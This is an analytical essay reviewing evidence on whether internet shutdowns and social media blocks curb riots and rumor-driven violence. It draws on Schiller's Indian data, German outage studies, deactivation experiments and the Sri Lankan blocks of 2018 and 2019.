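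Officials order shutdowns for whole districts or states, and operators switch off service at the towers inside them. Towers across the boundary keep working. Most towers reach less than 5 kilometers, but about one in a thousand reaches more than 20, and a few rural towers reach 70. Schiller used a database of 2.5 million Indian towers to work out where signals from working towers crossed into districts that were supposed to be offline.

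Indian districts are divided into subdistricts. Schiller placed a subdistrict in the control group if signals from outside covered at least half of it, assuming that people there could still get online. The treated group consisted of adjacent subdistricts that the same order had cut off and that lacked this coverage. Both groups were under the same order, so if officials issued it because they expected trouble, they expected it in both.

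After leaving out Kashmir, Schiller had 102 control subdistricts and 128 treated ones. Some appeared in more than one shutdown, and more than a tenth changed groups as operators built towers or as the area of the shutdown varied. For each of the 251 pairs of a subdistrict and a shutdown, Schiller counted riots in the week before and the week after the shutdown began, which gave 502 observations.

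The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in treated places with the change in untreated ones. In simplified form, the model is

riots = α + β₁(treated × after) + β₂(treated) + β₃(after) + fixed effects.

"Treated" is 1 for a subdistrict that lost service and 0 for a control. "After" is 1 for the second week and 0 for the first. The fixed effects account for lasting differences between subdistricts and between shutdowns. β₃ is then the change in the control group, and β₁ is the change in the treated group minus that change.

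| Group | Change in riots per subdistrict, from the week before to the week after |
|---|---|
| Controls, still reached by outside towers | −0.456 |
| Treated, cut off | −0.205 |
| Difference (β₁) | +0.251 |

Riots declined in both groups, but the decline was less than half as large where the internet went off. By Schiller's estimate, shutdowns slowed the decline but did not make riots more frequent than they had been the week before.

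This would explain why an official might sincerely believe that shutdowns work. An official who cuts service near the peak of a riot sees fewer riots the following week and has no reason to suspect that the number would have fallen further with the network on. The decline that Collyer and Wright found over the course of a shutdown may also be due to riots subsiding on their own.

Peaceful protests, armed clashes, and excessive force by police and soldiers changed by about the same amount in both groups. The result for excessive force makes it less likely that the difference in riots arose because police knew which subdistricts were still online and treated them differently.

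### How fragile the estimate is

Schiller's main method of calculating uncertainty gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.47 riots for the difference. Even if the direction is right, the true effect could be negligible or almost twice the estimate.

That method treats the observations as more independent than they probably are, since the same subdistricts appear repeatedly. When Schiller allowed for this by clustering the errors by subdistrict, the interval widened to about −0.05 to 0.55, and the result was significant only at the 10% level. Schiller considers this correction too conservative because some subdistricts switch groups. Another correction, which accounts for nearby places tending to have riots at the same time, put the result right at the 5% threshold.

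Rioters might have traveled to places that still had a signal. Replacing the treated subdistricts with others one step further from the controls tested for this and gave almost the same estimate, 0.253. The result is reassuring about the direction of the effect, although the test relies on the same controls.

The two groups differed in population more than Schiller suggests. The control subdistricts averaged about 636,000 people, compared with 465,000 in the treated group. Schiller writes that none of the differences between the groups is significant at the 10% level, but on the figures in the paper this one is. Larger towns may have more police and better roads, so order may return to them faster.

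Difference-in-differences also assumes that riots would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had lost service. Schiller found no significant difference between the groups in the number of riots during the week before, but one week is too short to show whether their trends already differed. Longer records from before each shutdown would make the comparison much more convincing.

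The signal map measures coverage, not use. Some people in the control group would have had a SIM card from an operator whose outside towers did not reach them, and some people in the treated group could pick up a weak signal. Both errors make the groups more alike than Schiller assumes, so a complete shutdown could have a larger effect than estimated.

The timing of the extra riots is also uncertain. Shutdowns in India rarely last more than five days, so the "after" week must often have included days when service was back. Some of the extra riots could therefore have been a delayed reaction. Rydzak describes a possible example from Kashmir in 2017, when authorities cut service during a by-election, officially to curb rumors. Once people were back online, they widely shared a video of soldiers using a protester as a human shield, which provoked further anger on the streets.

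Schiller also seems to include only subdistricts that had some unrest during the two weeks. If officials cut service early and no unrest followed, the subdistrict would be left out of the data, even if the shutdown had prevented the unrest. In an AI-fueled crisis, the case for a shutdown is strongest when officials catch a fake video before anyone has acted on it, but Schiller's results provide little evidence about that situation. They are more relevant once a crowd is already rioting, when it probably matters less whether an AI-made video or a real one first brought people out.

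### Why cutting service might prolong riots

Schiller considers four explanations. The first is dispersal, in which people who can no longer organize one large gathering online organize several small ones with their neighbors. The idea comes from Hassanpour's 2014 article *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest*, which found that protests in Egypt spread to more places after the government cut communications in January 2011. In later work on the same shutdown, summarized by Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020) in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, Hassanpour describes protests reaching new neighborhoods and cities under local leaders who did not depend on technology.

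Dispersal would undermine one of the main arguments for containment, because police can't easily guard likely targets if trouble appears in many places at once. But Egypt is weak evidence that the shutdown caused the spread. It is a single case, and the shutdown began on a Friday for which organizers had already called mass demonstrations after noon prayers, so protests might have spread across Cairo that day even with the network on.

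The Indian data offer only limited support for dispersal. Rydzak found no significant link between shutdowns and loosely organized protest. Schiller found that riots reached more subdistricts in the treated group, but peaceful protests did not spread in the same way. If people were simply meeting closer to home, peaceful protests should have spread too. When Schiller removed subdistricts that had riots only after the shutdown, the main estimate remained similar, at 0.279, so most of the effect seems to come from places where unrest had already started.

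The second explanation is that the shutdown itself makes people angry. Fewer than 0.5% of the event descriptions in Schiller's data mention a shutdown, so few crowds seem to have gathered mainly to oppose one. A shutdown could still have added to a crowd's anger without being mentioned in a brief news report.

In Nepal, a ban clearly became a grievance. On September 4, 2025, the government ordered a block on 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because their owners had not registered with the authorities. Young people protested in Kathmandu on September 8 against both the ban and corruption, and 19 people died in clashes, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025). The government lifted the ban that night, but the protests grew, and the prime minister resigned the next day.

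Nepal's platform ban came before the protests, so they can't have been the reason for it. TikTok had registered and stayed online, so the ban gave people something to protest about without taking away their means of organizing. But anger about corruption had been building before the ban, and by the second day people were also protesting the deaths. The government was also enforcing a registration rule, and people might accept a short block more readily if they could see a riot under way. The case shows that a platform block can help start unrest, but not how much of the unrest would have happened without the block.

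Schiller's third explanation is that people who can no longer complain online do it on the street. The draft does not test this. The fourth, which Schiller thinks most likely, is that people still gather but organizers can't direct them, and badly organized protests turn violent more often. This would explain why riots were affected and peaceful protests were not. But Schiller has no direct evidence about organization inside the crowds, so this explanation is an inference from the pattern of results.

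If the chaos explanation is right, shutdowns should do the most harm where a crowd has organizers who want to keep it peaceful. A mob that gathers because of a fake massacre video may have no such organizers. Cutting service might do less harm there than in Schiller's sample, which included protests over caste, citizenship and farming laws, some highly organized. But the people trying to calm such a mob, including clergy, relatives and local officials, also use phones.

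### Evidence from other countries

Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo examined daily counts of demonstrations and riots in African countries that cut internet or social media access between January 2017 and early May 2019. They plotted the counts before, during and after shutdowns in several countries, including Algeria, Ethiopia and Sudan, and saw no strong, immediate effect in either direction. When a shutdown followed sustained protests or riots, the unrest usually either jumped or continued much as before.

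In Ethiopia, for example, the two days with the most peaceful demonstrations were November 29, 2017, before a social media shutdown, and December 19, in the middle of it. Ethnic clashes also surged during the first few days of the disruption. These comparisons can't establish cause, and Rydzak and colleagues say they did not aim to. They chose countries where people were already protesting, so their charts, like Schiller's sample, miss preventive shutdowns.

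They also noticed that peaceful protests tend to come in bursts of a day or two, then pause while organizers regroup and participants rest. A government that cuts service just after a burst will almost always see less protest the next day. The useful test of the shutdown's effect is the next planned protest, which may be a week away.

Sudan's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that shutdowns turn protests into riots. Authorities blocked social media for 68 days starting in December 2018, shortly after riots had escalated in several cities. Facebook's share of social media page views fell from 56% to less than 10%, so the block had a large effect on what people used. Yet after a brief surge of rioting, the protest movement became more peaceful and coordinated. The Sudanese Professionals Association, an alliance of 17 unions, organized some of the protests in the capital. President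 Omar al-Bashir fell from power in April 2019.

When the platforms were blocked, Sudan's unions still had members, meetings and trusted leaders, and some users could get around the block. This may explain the difference. It would also fit the chaos explanation, since a shutdown disrupts a movement less when it has strong offline organization. Rydzak and colleagues suggest that offline organization matters but do not test it.

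Some shutdowns interrupt organizing, at least for a while. Six weeks after its 2021 coup, Myanmar's military ordered operators to block all mobile data, and much of the online resistance vanished overnight, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025), a qualitative study of the uprising in Bangladesh, reports that coordination stalled during the shutdown before people mobilized again. Such an interruption could help in a crisis driven by a single false rumor about who committed an attack, because the police may need only a few hours to identify the real attacker. It helps a government much less against a movement with lasting complaints, and most of the measured cases involve such movements.

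*A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) is the largest study whose results appear to favor shutdowns. It covers 125 countries from 2000 to 2019. Countries whose governments were more able to shut down the internet had fewer protests. The coefficient was −0.18 (95% interval −0.28 to −0.07), or about 16% fewer protests a year for each one-point increase in that ability, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. In a separate sample of 26 European countries, there was no clear relationship.

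Ruohonen interprets the main result as a sign that shutdowns reduce protest, but the variable measures whether a government could cut the internet, not whether it did. Governments with that ability often have other ways to discourage protest, such as mass arrests and control of television. Ruohonen adjusts for some forms of online control, along with population and income, but not for how democratic a country is. The protest counts are annual, and a one-day shutdown is unlikely to change a year's total much. The coefficient probably reflects the kind of state that can shut down the internet more than the effect of shutdowns.

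The result also has little to do with the violence that officials usually fear from a false rumor. Ruohonen's data include only protests against a government or its policies, so they exclude mob attacks on a religious minority. When Ruohonen split the countries by political polarization, the coefficient was −0.95 in the less polarized half and only −0.03 in the more polarized half, where people are presumably quicker to believe the worst of one another.

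## Accidental outages and experiments in going offline

Officials order internet shutdowns when they expect trouble, and this selection effect weakens most studies of shutdowns. Accidental outages, such as those caused by a provider's equipment failing, avoid it. Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, in *Destination Unreachable*, compared ordered shutdowns with spontaneous outages in 155 countries from January 2018 to August 2021. An election made a shutdown about 16 times as likely on a given day, a protest 9 times and a coup roughly 300 times. None of these events made a spontaneous outage more likely.

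An outage can serve as a natural experiment because it cuts some people off in a nearly random way that researchers don't control. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) used outages in Germany to study attacks on refugees. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that disconnecting people can reduce violence.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Around a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016. Two nonprofits, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were property damage to refugee homes, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz assigned each incident to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks.

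The study measured online hostility by counting the weekly posts that contained the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. It also located many of the page's active users. Attacks rose in weeks with more of these posts, and they rose most in places with many AfD page users. Bochum and Hannover, for example, differ by about one standard deviation in page users per resident. The model predicts that attacks rise more from a quiet week to a hostile one in the city with more users per resident. The extra rise equals about 35% of the average attack rate.

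This pattern alone doesn't show that Facebook caused any attacks. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), a blog post about an earlier draft, noted that the big spike in the data coincided with the New Year's assaults in Cologne, which could have provoked both angry posts and attacks. It also quoted analyst Ben Thompson's objection that towns with many AfD page users differ from other towns in many ways.

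Müller and Schwarz partly answered Thompson by repeating the analysis with users of Nutella's Facebook page as a measure of general Facebook use, and they got similar results. The outages are better evidence against both objections. If news from Cologne on television and in newspapers had provoked attacks, a fault at a local internet provider should not have prevented them.

The outage data came from Heise Online, a German technology site that collects users' reports of internet faults. Müller and Schwarz dropped faults shorter than 24 hours and kept the quarter of cases with the most reports per resident. This left 313 severe outages, each affecting one municipality in one week. The attack rate during these outages was about 70% below the mean, after adjusting for lasting differences between places and for national changes from week to week. Local users also posted and commented less on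 the AfD page, so they don't seem to have simply switched to their phones.

Eight nationwide Facebook outages provided a second test. The attack rate was about 40% lower in weeks with an outage. Because the rest of the internet kept running, this result points more directly to social media as the cause. But each outage hit the whole country at once, so the 40% figure compares a handful of weeks with all the others. A similar drop could have appeared if the outages happened to fall in weeks with little news about refugees.

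### What the triple difference compares

Müller and Schwarz also tested whether outages broke the link between online hostility and attacks. They used a triple-difference design, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. The invented numbers below show how it works. Each entry in the first two columns is the rise in attacks from a quiet week to a week with many hostile posts.

| | Towns with many AfD page users | Towns with few | Difference |
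|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | +5 | +2 | 3 |
| Internet outage | +2 | +2 | 0 |

In a hostile week with normal service, attacks rise by 3 more in towns with many users than in towns with few, but during an outage that gap disappears. The triple difference is 0 − 3 = −3, so the 3 extra attacks seem to depend on being online. Factors that make all towns more violent in a hostile week cancel out, as do factors that make AfD-leaning towns more violent in such weeks with or without an outage.

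In simplified form, the actual model is

attacks per refugee = β(users × posts) + λ(outage × users × posts) + other terms.

β measures the link with normal service and λ measures how an outage changes it. If outages removed the link exactly, λ would equal −β. Müller and Schwarz estimated β at 0.369 and λ at −2.037, so the link did vanish, but taken literally the numbers imply that it reversed and became several times stronger. They explain the large estimate by saying that outages cut users off completely. A complete cut could bring the link down to zero, but it's hard to see why hostile weeks would then become safer in the towns with the most AfD users. The standard error implies a 95% interval of about −3.65 to −0.42, so the real change may have been much smaller.

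For the Facebook failures, the two numbers nearly cancel out, at 0.398 and −0.327, but the second is significant only at the 10% level unless the model includes more controls.

Müller and Schwarz used a placebo test to check whether chance could have produced the result. They picked 313 municipality-weeks at random, treated them as the outages and reran the analysis. They did this 500 times. The real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the random sets, and the figure in a similar test for the Facebook failures was 95%.

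The test is useful, but it may make the internet result look more certain than it is. The fake outages were independent of one another, but many large real ones began with a fault at a single provider, which could have cut off several neighboring towns in the same week. In that case, 313 real outages would provide less information than 313 fake ones.

### How few attacks the result rests on

Attacks on refugees were rare in any one place, with 3,335 incidents in almost 496,000 municipality-weeks, or one for every 149. An average set of 313 municipality-weeks would therefore include about two attacks. A 70% reduction from two means one attack or none. If attacks were independent of one another, a set of that size would have none about one time in eight by chance.

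This arithmetic is cruder than the model, which counts attacks relative to the number of refugees and adjusts for lasting differences between towns, but the model still relies on the same small number of attacks. A broader measure of outages gave similar results, which helps because it covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, in which about eight attacks would be normal. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than the figure of 70%, because the standard error allows for anything from a reduction of about 28% to the disappearance of all attacks.

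Both percentages come from the 2019 working paper. The journal version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), keeps the outage method and concludes that social media can help violent crime spread. It also finds that right-wing posts contain narrower and more loaded content than news reports. In a later chapter for Campante, Durante and Tesei's *The Political Economy of Social Media*, Müller and Schwarz plot the probability of an attack instead of the attack rate. They report that the link between this probability and online hostility "completely disappears" during internet outages, but they don't repeat the 70% figure.

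### From accidental outages to ordered shutdowns

The German outages were about as harmless as an internet outage can be. Nobody announced them, and nobody had reason to suspect the government of hiding something. Households that lost their connection probably blamed the provider. In Nepal, by contrast, the platform block itself became a reason to protest.

The outages also left most sources of reliable news in place. Television, radio and newspapers carried on as usual, and people in the next town were still online. Many of the faults affected home connections, so some residents still had mobile data. The outages therefore reduced exposure to hostile posts while removing far fewer sources of reliable news than a blackout does.

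The type of violence was different too. One person or a small group can set fire to a refugee home, and the target doesn't move. When Müller and Schwarz separated the incidents by type, online hostility predicted arson, assault and property damage, but had no clear link with incidents at demonstrations, the closest thing in the data to a riot.

This may explain why Schiller found the opposite in India, where riots subsided more slowly in places that lost service. Someone at home deciding whether to attack a refugee shelter may be influenced by what he reads that evening, while a crowd already on the street has other sources of anger. Both findings could be correct, in which case disconnection would help more before a crowd forms than afterward.

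It's also unclear how outages reduced the attacks. Müller and Schwarz think the posts led some potential attackers to act, but an internet outage also makes it harder to arrange an attack. They also considered whether potential attackers were busy fixing their connections. They argue that this should have mattered most in areas with high internet use, but they found no extra effect there. The Facebook failures left other ways of communicating intact, which is some evidence that outages worked by reducing exposure to the posts rather than by disrupting planning.

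Distraction also seems to have weakened the link. Online hostility predicted fewer additional attacks in weeks when Germans were searching for news about Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European soccer championship. So exposure may have mattered partly because it kept people thinking about refugees. If so, an ordered shutdown could be less effective than an accidental one, because people may take it as a sign that something serious is happening.

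The study also compares whole weeks and counts only faults that last at least a day, so it can't show whether a six-hour shutdown would work. If an attacker waited until the week after the outage, the attack would still count as prevented.

Applying the result to an AI-fueled crisis requires two more assumptions. The first is that people react to synthetic media much as they react to angry posts by their neighbors, which seems plausible if they can't tell the difference. The second, that a single shocking falsehood affects people the way months of general hostility do, is less certain, because one convincing video of a massacre might move people to act the first time they see it, before any shutdown begins. The German data are more relevant to a campaign in which automated accounts post hateful material week after week, but few governments could justify a shutdown that lasted as long as the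 campaign.

### Paying people to log off

The German study measured violence, while deactivation experiments instead measure what people believe. Researchers randomly assign some volunteers to stop using a service for a set time and compare them with volunteers who keep using it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

One of these trials dealt with the kind of content that AI makes easy to produce. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce...*, from CSMaP, a New York University research center on social media and politics, describes the trial. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and told a random group of them to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks and not to tap on any that arrived. Text messages still came through, so the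 trial resembled throttling more than a blackout.

After the vote, participants looked at eight headlines, four true and four false, and said which they had seen before and which they thought were true. Recall of the false rumors was 0.38 standard deviations lower in the group without media. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group recalled fewer false rumors than about 65% of the comparison group. Recall of true news also fell, but by considerably less.

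On average, the trial did not change how accurately people judged the headlines, how polarized they were or how they felt about their lives. But people who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumors, while those who rarely got any became significantly worse. CSMaP doesn't establish why. Perhaps the second group mostly received political items that friends had already checked or argued about. A shutdown would affect both groups, since officials couldn't disconnect only the people it would help.

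A later, larger trial ran before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 finished, including 653 in India. Some participants gave up WhatsApp media for four weeks, and others limited themselves to five minutes of WhatsApp a day. The comparison group changed its behavior for only three days. Participants who cut back saw less misinformation, less news and fewer uncivil political arguments. They were also happier and less anxious, and they did more offline. But again they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and their political attitudes, including their feelings toward other ethnic and religious groups, did not change meaningfully.

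In the United States, Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for a month. According to a summary by Campante and colleagues, those who left spent more time with other people and were slightly happier. They knew less about politics but were less polarized, and about as likely to vote. A later trial by Allcott and colleagues, covering Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, did not confirm the effect on polarization. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Ventura 2025) lists the later trial among the studies that changed what people saw without changing their political attitudes.

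In July 2019, Asimovic and colleagues asked Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, which the researchers had not expected. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed a person's surroundings were. Someone who lives almost entirely among their own group may meet other groups mainly online, so going offline could remove friendlier contacts along with hateful posts. This is one small trial, but it deserves attention because Bosnia's recent ethnic war makes it more similar than the United States to the places where governments fear that rumors will lead to killing.

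These trials show that using a service less reduces exposure to falsehoods, and usually to some real news too. They give little reason to think it makes people harder to fool. The case for containment can survive this because it doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. But people who see a rumor after a shutdown ends will probably find it about as believable as they would have before.

### One volunteer or a whole town

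When one person in a town of 10,000 leaves WhatsApp, a rumor spreads almost exactly as it would have otherwise, so the trials measure what happens to someone who receives less, not whether the rumor keeps spreading. A shutdown could reduce exposure by more than the trials suggest, because no friends remain online to pass on what they have seen. It could also do more damage, because people lose ways to check what they hear. A volunteer in a trial who hears a frightening story can turn on the television, look at a news site or ask a friend to check, but during a blackout the friend is offline too and the local reporter can't file stories.

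Volunteers also know why they are offline and when they will be back online, and the researchers pay them. Nobody in the trials had to wonder whether soldiers were coming or whether a relative was safe. The volunteers' better mood is therefore a poor guide to how people feel during a shutdown, which is probably closer to the fear that Bangladeshis abroad described.

The trials probably understate how much people depend on these services. Ventura decided against asking anyone to give up WhatsApp entirely because people rely on it so heavily in their personal and professional lives. Asking them to quit would have raised ethical problems, and the few people willing to take part would have been unusual. A government that blocks WhatsApp forces everyone to do what researchers thought they couldn't reasonably ask of paid volunteers.

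Logging off barely changes attitudes in the trials, yet German outages may have cut attacks by more than half. Both findings could hold if a small group of potential attackers responds strongly to what they read while the average user doesn't respond at all. Very few people commit such attacks. Even if each of the 3,335 German incidents had involved ten different people, the attackers would make up about one in 2,400 residents. A trial with 2,220 participants would include roughly one such person, and people who volunteer for academic studies are probably less likely than average to be among them.

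Larger trials will help with only some of this. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* page describes a plan, dated December 2025, for a trial in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks. It would measure attitudes between groups in many more places, which could show whether the Bosnian result was unusual. But the participants would still live among people who stay online. To measure the effect of disconnecting everyone, researchers would have to choose whole towns at random and cut them off, and an ethics board would be very unlikely to agree to that during a crisis.

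### Two days offline in rural India

One trial did ask people to give up the internet altogether. In *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis tested whether living through a shutdown makes people less willing to support one. They expected it would, because people tend to turn against water cuts, power cuts and road tolls once they are affected themselves. In an earlier national survey, 56% of Indians supported shutdowns.

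In August 2024, a survey firm recruited 246 people in villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. Surveyors set each person's phone to stop using data after 10 megabytes, which cut off the internet almost at once, and met the participants again 48 hours later. Each participant received 1,000 rupees (about 12 US dollars), nearly twice the local daily wage. Participants answered the same questions about shutdowns before and after the 48 hours, then recorded a voice message about the experience.

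*The Paradox of Internet Shutdowns*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that more than 80% of participants supported shutdowns at the start. After two days offline, support had risen by 3.6% and opposition had fallen by 2.4%. If these are percentage points, about nine more people were in favor and six fewer were against. Garimella and colleagues do not consider the shift significant. In their voice messages, participants often said they had spent the time with family, at community events or on improving themselves.

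There was no comparison group that stayed online, so the small rise might have happened anyway. Of the few people who had opposed shutdowns, 46% said afterward that they supported them, but some may not have changed their minds. If some of them had answered carelessly the first time, many would have moved to the majority view when asked again.

The sample was also unusual in that it was 93% male and 99% Hindu, and most participants supported the ruling party, whose governments have ordered many of India's shutdowns. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded anyone who needed the internet for work during those two days. Participants tended to be light internet users who didn't rely on digital payments. No riot was going on during the experiment, and their neighbors' phones still worked.

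The trial does show that a short, peaceful loss of service doesn't turn supporters into opponents. A government could therefore keep public backing for shutdowns whether or not they stop violence, particularly among people who have little to lose from them. Recruitment may be more informative than the survey answers. Only about one in ten people approached agreed to take part, and the survey firm thought reaching the planned sample size, roughly twice as large, might require up to ten times the payment. Many of those who refused said they needed the internet for their work or personal lives, and an ordered shutdown would have disconnected them without asking or paying them.

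## What happened to rumors during shutdowns in Sri Lanka and India

Very few researchers have tracked a rumor while a shutdown was in force, mainly because the shutdown removes the data. They usually follow rumors through public posts, shares and searches, all of which a blackout stops in the affected area. People there keep talking but leave no record. A platform block leaves more to study because some users get around it, but researchers can learn little from those users' posts about what everyone else is hearing. After Sri Lanka blocked social media in 2019, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that such blocks had become routine there, yet "no real research" had tested whether they worked.

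The best remaining evidence comes from two platform blocks in Sri Lanka and a months-long shutdown in the Indian state of Manipur. It consists of counts of Facebook activity, a national survey, fact-checks and accounts from people who were there.

### Kandy, March 2018

In early 2018, false stories circulated in Sri Lanka that Muslims were secretly sterilizing the Sinhala Buddhist majority. In the eastern town of Ampara, people attacked a mosque and Muslim businesses after an online rumor that a restaurant was putting sterilization pills in its food. No such pill exists. Around the same time, several Muslim men beat a Sinhala truck driver in a road-rage incident, and he later died. BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook* reports that on March 5, after the driver's death, an anti-Muslim campaigner named Amith Weerasinghe, who had more than 150,000 Facebook followers, posted a video urging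 Sinhala people in the Kandy area to "wake up". Mobs in the district burned Muslim homes, shops and mosques that week, and at least two people died.

On March 7, the telecom regulator ordered a three-day block on social media, but it lasted eight days. Gunawardene (2018), in *Debating Social Media Block in Sri Lanka*, reports that Facebook and Instagram were unavailable, while WhatsApp and Viber still carried text but no images, audio or video. According to Freedom House, the government also restricted connections in Kandy district. The telecommunications minister told BuzzFeed News that Facebook could take three or four months to respond to complaints, so the government had "no alternative".

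According to Daily Mirror's *Social media blocked for over 24 hrs in SL after bombing*, Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a researcher at the Colombo think tank LIRNEasia, studied more than 60,000 Facebook posts and concluded that the block hadn't worked. Activity stayed at roughly the level of January and February. Snip's *In the aftermath of Easter Sunday's attacks, researchers criticize Sri Lanka's block* adds that activity did fall during the block, but only to where it had been before the violence.

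A fall to the normal level could still be a large effect, because people probably post more than usual during a riot. If the riots had raised activity from a normal level of 100 to 150, a block that brought it back to 100 would have cut it by a third. But activity could also have dropped because the riots were ending, and Wijeratne's comparison can't separate the two causes. The reported figures also cover Facebook activity in general, so they don't show whether false stories became more or less common.

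The BuzzFeed News analysis is better evidence that people got around the block. It found that extremists, officials and news outlets kept posting, and that Google searches for "VPN" jumped. It's less clear how many people got around it. One official estimated nearly three million, according to a New York Times report quoted in TechYes' *Sri lanka facebook ban easter bombings social networks*. That would be about half of the country's roughly six million Facebook users.

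LIRNEasia's own survey suggests a lower figure. It covered 2,017 households and individuals in 100 local divisions across all nine provinces between December 2018 and January 2019. The sample was meant to represent everyone aged 15 to 65, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, but the margin must be wider for social media users, who were only part of the sample. Ada Derana's *Social media users say 'OK' to blocking during times of unrest* (2019) reports that 90% of social media users remembered the March 2018 block. Of those, 64% said it had not affected their use, and 22% of that group said they had used a VPN.

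That is about 14% of the people who remembered the block (0.64 × 0.22). Another 33% said the block did affect them, and some of them may also have used VPNs. Even if all of them had, the total would be only 47%, so the official's estimate looks too high unless people were reluctant to tell an interviewer they had bypassed a government order.

The 64% figure doesn't necessarily mean that the block failed. Half of the unaffected group said they didn't rely on social media to keep in touch with family and friends, so many of them may have gone without it for a week and not minded, and seen fewer rumors as a result.

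The survey also found that 58% of social media users thought it was right for a government to block social media or the internet during national unrest, while 26% disagreed. LIRNEasia published these results a month after the Easter bombings of April 2019 but conducted the interviews before them. Helani Galpaya, LIRNEasia's chief executive, thought the rumors had probably "moved offline" during the block. The published results don't test this, but police reportedly found thousands of leaflets inciting attacks on Muslims in a suspect's office in Kandy, according to Colombo Telegraph, so some of the organizers had a way to reach people without the internet.

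The block also came late. Weerasinghe's video had been up for two days by March 7, and that day a mob burned down a Muslim family's furniture store. Police arrested Weerasinghe and several suspected associates on March 8, so the arrests could explain any later drop in violence just as well as the block could. The block's clearest result was getting Facebook's attention. The company reportedly had only two moderators who spoke Sinhala, and officials and civil society groups said it had ignored years of complaints. After the block, it sent a senior delegation to Sri Lanka and pledged to appoint more Sinhala-speaking moderators. The government restored access hours after the delegation's meetings.

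### The Easter bombings, April 2019

On April 21, 2019, suicide bombers attacked churches and hotels in Sri Lanka and killed more than 250 people. The government blocked Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, Viber and Snapchat the same day, saying false news reports were spreading on social media. Global Voices (2019) describes the block as preemptive, meant to prevent rumors and reprisals that officials expected. It therefore avoided the delay that had weakened the 2018 block. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Social media still blocked in Sri Lanka following terror attack* (2019) reports that Twitter remained available and that sites offering VPNs were among those blocked.

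Many false stories circulated during the nine-day block and in the weeks after it. Daily FT's *Fake news rampant after Sri Lanka attacks despite social media ban* (2019) summarizes half a dozen fact-checks by the news agency AFP. People posted old photos of coffins from the civil war as pictures of the bombing victims. A 2018 video of police arresting a man in a burqa reappeared with the claim that he was involved in the attacks. A five-year-old photo from India of men in "ISIS" T-shirts circulated as a picture of a terrorist cell in eastern Sri Lanka. AFP also mentions a Twitter account, supposedly an army brigadier's, that blamed India for the bombings, but Twitter was never blocked, so this example doesn't show that rumors got past the block.

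Snip lists other rumors that spread during the first four days, including hoax warnings of another attack and claims that someone had contaminated the drinking water. People also heard that police would arrest anyone caught using a VPN, a rumor nobody would have had a reason to start without the block.

Sanjana Hattotuwa, a researcher at the Centre for Policy Alternatives in Colombo, monitored about 1,000 Facebook accounts that week. In *The anger without a cure* (2019), a newspaper column reposted by the blog One Island Two Nations, he reports that by the end of the week every group of accounts was posting more and getting more engagement than the week before. Activity on a group of gossip pages may have dipped in the first two days, but the column is unclear on this. He also wrote in the Peace and Justice Studies Association's *Easter Sunday in Sri Lanka* that violent rhetoric against Muslims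 grew despite the block.

These figures have the same weakness as Wijeratne's. The bombings would have raised activity enormously with or without a block, so a rise from the previous week doesn't show that the block had no effect. Some videos had more views than Sri Lanka has people, which suggests that much of the audience was abroad. The data do show that blocking the platforms on the first day did not stop anti-Muslim content from growing.

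Violence also broke out after the block ended. In May, people in the town of Chilaw took a shopkeeper's Facebook comment, "1 day u will cry", as a threat and attacked mosques and Muslim-owned shops. Firstpost reported that the government responded with another block. To prevent the attacks, the earlier block would have had to last for weeks longer. The comment was also real, so the problem was how people read it.

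### Residents' arguments and official claims

Sri Lankans disagreed about the 2019 block. Global Voices quotes a Colombo resident who feared that, without it, people could have coordinated riots against Muslims on social media. This argument doesn't depend on rumors, so the false stories that got through don't refute it. Himal Kotelawala, an editor at the news site Republic Next, told CPJ that the block was necessary because of the misinformation he had seen on Facebook and WhatsApp. Sinha Ratnatunga, editor of The Sunday Times, said people understood the reasons for the block but wondered how long it would last.

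Opponents emphasized what people had lost. A Sri Lankan engineer in Sydney told AFP that he kept calling his sister in Colombo on WhatsApp and got no answer. He had forgotten her landline number and learned of the block only when he reached a friend using a VPN. Wijeratne told CNN (2019) that the block "helps spread fear, uncertainty and doubt". CNN also reported that little of the praise for the block came from Sri Lankans. LIRNEasia's survey suggests more local support, at least for blocks in general, and reporters who seek comment from researchers and activists may hear from an unusually critical group.

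Another objection is that a block leaves official claims unchallenged. The Sri Lankan government kept posting on Facebook during its block. The public had good reason to check its claims, because reports soon emerged that intelligence agencies had received warnings of the bombings, and the president and prime minister disagreed about who had known. Selva (2019), in *The Sri Lankan government's social media ban may obscure the truth*, argued that the block could keep people from finding out what was happening in their own country.

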